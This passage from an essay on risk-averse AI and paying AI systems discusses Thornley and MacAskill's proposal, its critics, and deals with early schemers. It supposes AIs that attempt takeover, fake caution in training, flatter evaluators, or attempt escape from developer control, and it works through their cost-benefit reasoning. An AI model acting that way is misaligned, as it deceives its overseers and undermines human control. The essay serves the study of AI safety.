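| 50% | 90% | $81 | 56% |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | $240 | 91% |
| 99% | 99.9% | $471 | 99.1% |
| 95% | 90% | No payment is enough | No share is enough |

The risk-averse AI cares very little about the size of the offer and a lot about whether people will keep their word. In the last row, it would try to take over the world to secure a few hundred dollars. A party that wants almost nothing can still be dangerous if it thinks it is more likely to get what it wants by force than by relying on the other side to keep its word.

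If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 now is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day, or about 0.1% of what leading AI companies charge for the same amount of output from their best models. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more, which would leave a margin for error, and the AI might deserve the money.

The exact value of *α* matters less than one might expect. If it were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would want about $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for a day of superintelligent work. But *α* can also be too large. If it were 1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than work for a 51% chance of $394.

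Ordinary diminishing returns would not be enough, because by the earlier formula an AI with logarithmic values would want 10 billion stars to give up an even chance of winning 10²⁰, and no company could credibly promise that. Thornley and MacAskill's formula also has the advantage that the AI makes the same choices between gambles however rich it is. It wouldn't take bigger risks as it saved its wages, and its trainers would know which choice to reward without knowing what else it owned.

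### Whether the training would work

Thornley and MacAskill want developers to offer AI systems choices between lotteries, reward the choices that fit the formula, and actually pay out the winnings. They also suggest paying AI systems during their other training, with payments calculated so that whatever earns the most reward also satisfies the AI most. They are optimistic for two main reasons. First, it is easier to check whether an AI chose the right lottery than whether it wrote a million lines of code as instructed. Second, many different outcomes would be acceptable, since an AI could care about paperclips or anything else as long as it wanted only modest resources.

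Nobody can safely train an AI on a real chance to take over the world, so developers would have to hope that caution about small sums carried over to vast ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. Thornley, who co-wrote the paper, and MacAskill report that the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly, even to astronomically high stakes. Thornley says the models were small, with about 8 billion parameters. It is also much easier to answer a question about an enormous prize cautiously than to pass up a real opportunity to seize one, and a scheming AI could fake caution in training.

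In a LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Alex Mallen worries that risk aversion would conflict with good motives, because an AI that helps to run a company or negotiate a slowdown in AI development has to take some risks to gain resources. Thornley replies that employers can get risk-averse agents to take risks on their behalf. Hedge fund traders dislike risking their own money, but their bonuses encourage them to take risks with the fund's. Mallen prefers to treat risk aversion as a backup for AI systems that are probably misaligned but less than about 80% likely to succeed in a takeover, and Thornley also calls it a failsafe.

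Another critic in the *Risk-Averse AIs* discussion would rather some AI systems were willing to gamble, because a failed takeover attempt would give people much clearer evidence of danger than an AI that took a payment and confessed. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a similar worry about losing "warning shots". Thornley answers that an AI might not attempt a takeover unless its chance of success was above 1%, which is a large risk to accept for evidence. He also suggests a safer test, in which people give the AI money, tell it to donate the money to a named charity, promise not to punish it, and see whether it buys paperclips instead.

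Steven Byrnes's objection concerns work that people can't easily check. Suppose people ask a risk-averse AI how to keep a far more powerful successor safe, and pay it only if they adopt its plan. If they probably wouldn't recognise good advice, the AI has a reason to flatter them or rebel. Thornley would pay it for behaving well whether or not people adopted the plan, and add a bonus years later if they survived and judged the work good. In the earlier example, a five-year delay would raise the price from $394 to about $633. The bonus gives the AI a reason to be honest only if it expects that people will eventually be able to judge its work.

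### Threats and the risk from the employer

Wei Dai asked how such an AI would respond to threats. Its satisfaction has an upper limit but may have no lower one. Suppose it likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, and *w* in the formula is the number of blue ones minus the number of red ones. A world with 1,000 more red than blue would score about −22,000, while the best possible world scores 1. A credible threat to make red paperclips could therefore influence the AI far more than any wage. This combination of limited goods and unlimited bads makes executed threats so damaging.

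Thornley replies that the AI should obey whoever can make rewards and punishments depend most closely on what it does. Its developers can watch it more closely than an outsider can, and the "enemy" might be a test they set up. They could also pay it extra for reporting threats. If that weren't enough, they might make small counter-threats, though Thornley isn't sure whether developers would find this ethically acceptable.

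Dai also argued that the developers would be a danger to the AI. Once it had a comfortable sum, it would mainly want to keep it, and they could wipe it out through malice, error or a change of policy. This risk would build up every year, while the risk in escaping comes only once. Thornley answers that such an AI cares mostly about its next $400, which it would earn in 40 days at $10 a day. Even with a 1% chance each year that the developers would ruin it, the chance over 40 days would be only about 0.1%, and an escape attempt would probably be riskier. This reply is more convincing if the AI can spend its wages as they arrive than if it has to leave them in an account that the developers control.

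### Paying AI systems as they are

Developers could also make deals with AI systems that nobody had trained to be risk-averse. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers AI systems that secretly work against people but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. An AI that could easily take over would have no reason to accept a deal, but a weaker one might not have a better option. People could offer it resources in return for revealing its real goals and helping to guard against stronger successors, which might not share those goals anyway. A commenter on the paper adds that if such an AI's desire for resources levels off even at the scale of the universe, securing its cooperation would take only a tiny fraction of the future's resources.

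An AI with linear values can demand a large payment even for a small task. Thornley and MacAskill imagine asking an AI to do safety work that would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A linear AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while their risk-averse AI would do the work for $1.99.

Some AI systems may already have wants that are easy to satisfy. Alex Mallen (2026), in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, gives the example of an AI that wants training to reinforce its behaviour. Developers could often do this, as long as the AI didn't mind whether the copy they updated was the one doing important work. But once its easily satisfied wants were met, a more ambitious one might become its main motive, as can happen to a person who becomes very rich. Mallen also doubts that satisfying such wants would restrain AI systems vastly more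 powerful than humanity.

AI systems have good reasons to doubt human promises. Lukas Finnveden (2025) notes in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that people control much of the information an AI receives, so it can't easily tell a real offer from a test. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* adds that no company can guarantee how anyone will treat its old models in the distant future, and that overpromising could make people less credible. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore recommends deals that both sides can complete and check soon.

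By the formula above, a risk-averse AI would prefer $500 next month to a galaxy in a century if it thought the $500 was more likely to arrive. An AI that values resources linearly might prefer the galaxy even if it thought the promise was almost certainly false. Training AI systems to want less and persuading them that people will pay can therefore partly substitute for each other.

### Digital minds that benefit more than people

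Paying AI systems may also be a matter of justice. Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than any human, because they could multiply far faster and could be super-beneficiaries, which gain more wellbeing from the same resources. The case for their proposed split, which gives humans 0.01% of everything, doesn't depend much on how large the minds' advantage in wellbeing is.

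Suppose digital minds get 1,000 times as much wellbeing per unit of resources as people do, and that wellbeing rises in proportion to resources for both. Suppose also that 8 billion people and the digital minds have 10²² stars to share.

| People's share | Total wellbeing, as a share of the maximum | Stars for each person alive |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.1% | 1.25 trillion |
| Half | 50.05% | 625 billion |
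| 1% | 99% | 12.5 billion |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 125 million |

If the advantage were a millionfold, the first row would fall to 0.0001%, but the last row would still be 99.99%, because leaving people a share can never reduce the value a total utilitarian could get by more than that share. The more digital minds can benefit, the more a total utilitarian loses if people keep everything, while the loss from satisfying people barely changes.

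It is less clear who the other party to this bargain would be. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh people. One mind might gain enormously from resources, or a great many ordinary minds might together gain more than people do.

In the first case, the mind itself is resource-hungry if its wellbeing keeps rising in proportion to its resources. In the second, the existing minds might be easy to satisfy. If a trillion of them each wanted one star, they would need only a ten-billionth of the total, and they and the people could all have what they wanted. The remaining stars would matter only to someone who wanted still more minds to exist, perhaps a human utilitarian. Those minds could not take part in the negotiation because they would not exist yet.

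The speed of copying also makes it risky to share resources by headcount. If people and digital minds began in equal numbers and only the digital minds grew, 14 doublings would bring the people's share below 0.01%, and 40 would bring it below a trillionth. People would do better to agree early on a fixed share, and they might accept a small one. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, digital minds would also bring massive economic growth. If the economy grew to 10,000 times its present size, 0.01% of it would equal today's entire output.

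Developers may also be able to choose whether to create minds that need galaxies or minds that are happy with 10 cents a day. The second kind would leave far more for everyone else. But if such minds have interests that matter morally, one party to the trade would have designed the other to ask for little.

Dai compares the arrangement to seizing an object a scientist treasures and threatening to destroy it unless he works for nominal pay. Thornley thinks a fairer comparison is an employee who earns enough to be almost completely satisfied, perhaps more than $1 billion a year, and who will lose the job if caught undermining the employer. Thornley's comparison fits better if the AI is free to leave and to spend its money as it likes. Thornley and MacAskill would let it spend its wages subject to safety checks, but it could not safely leave.
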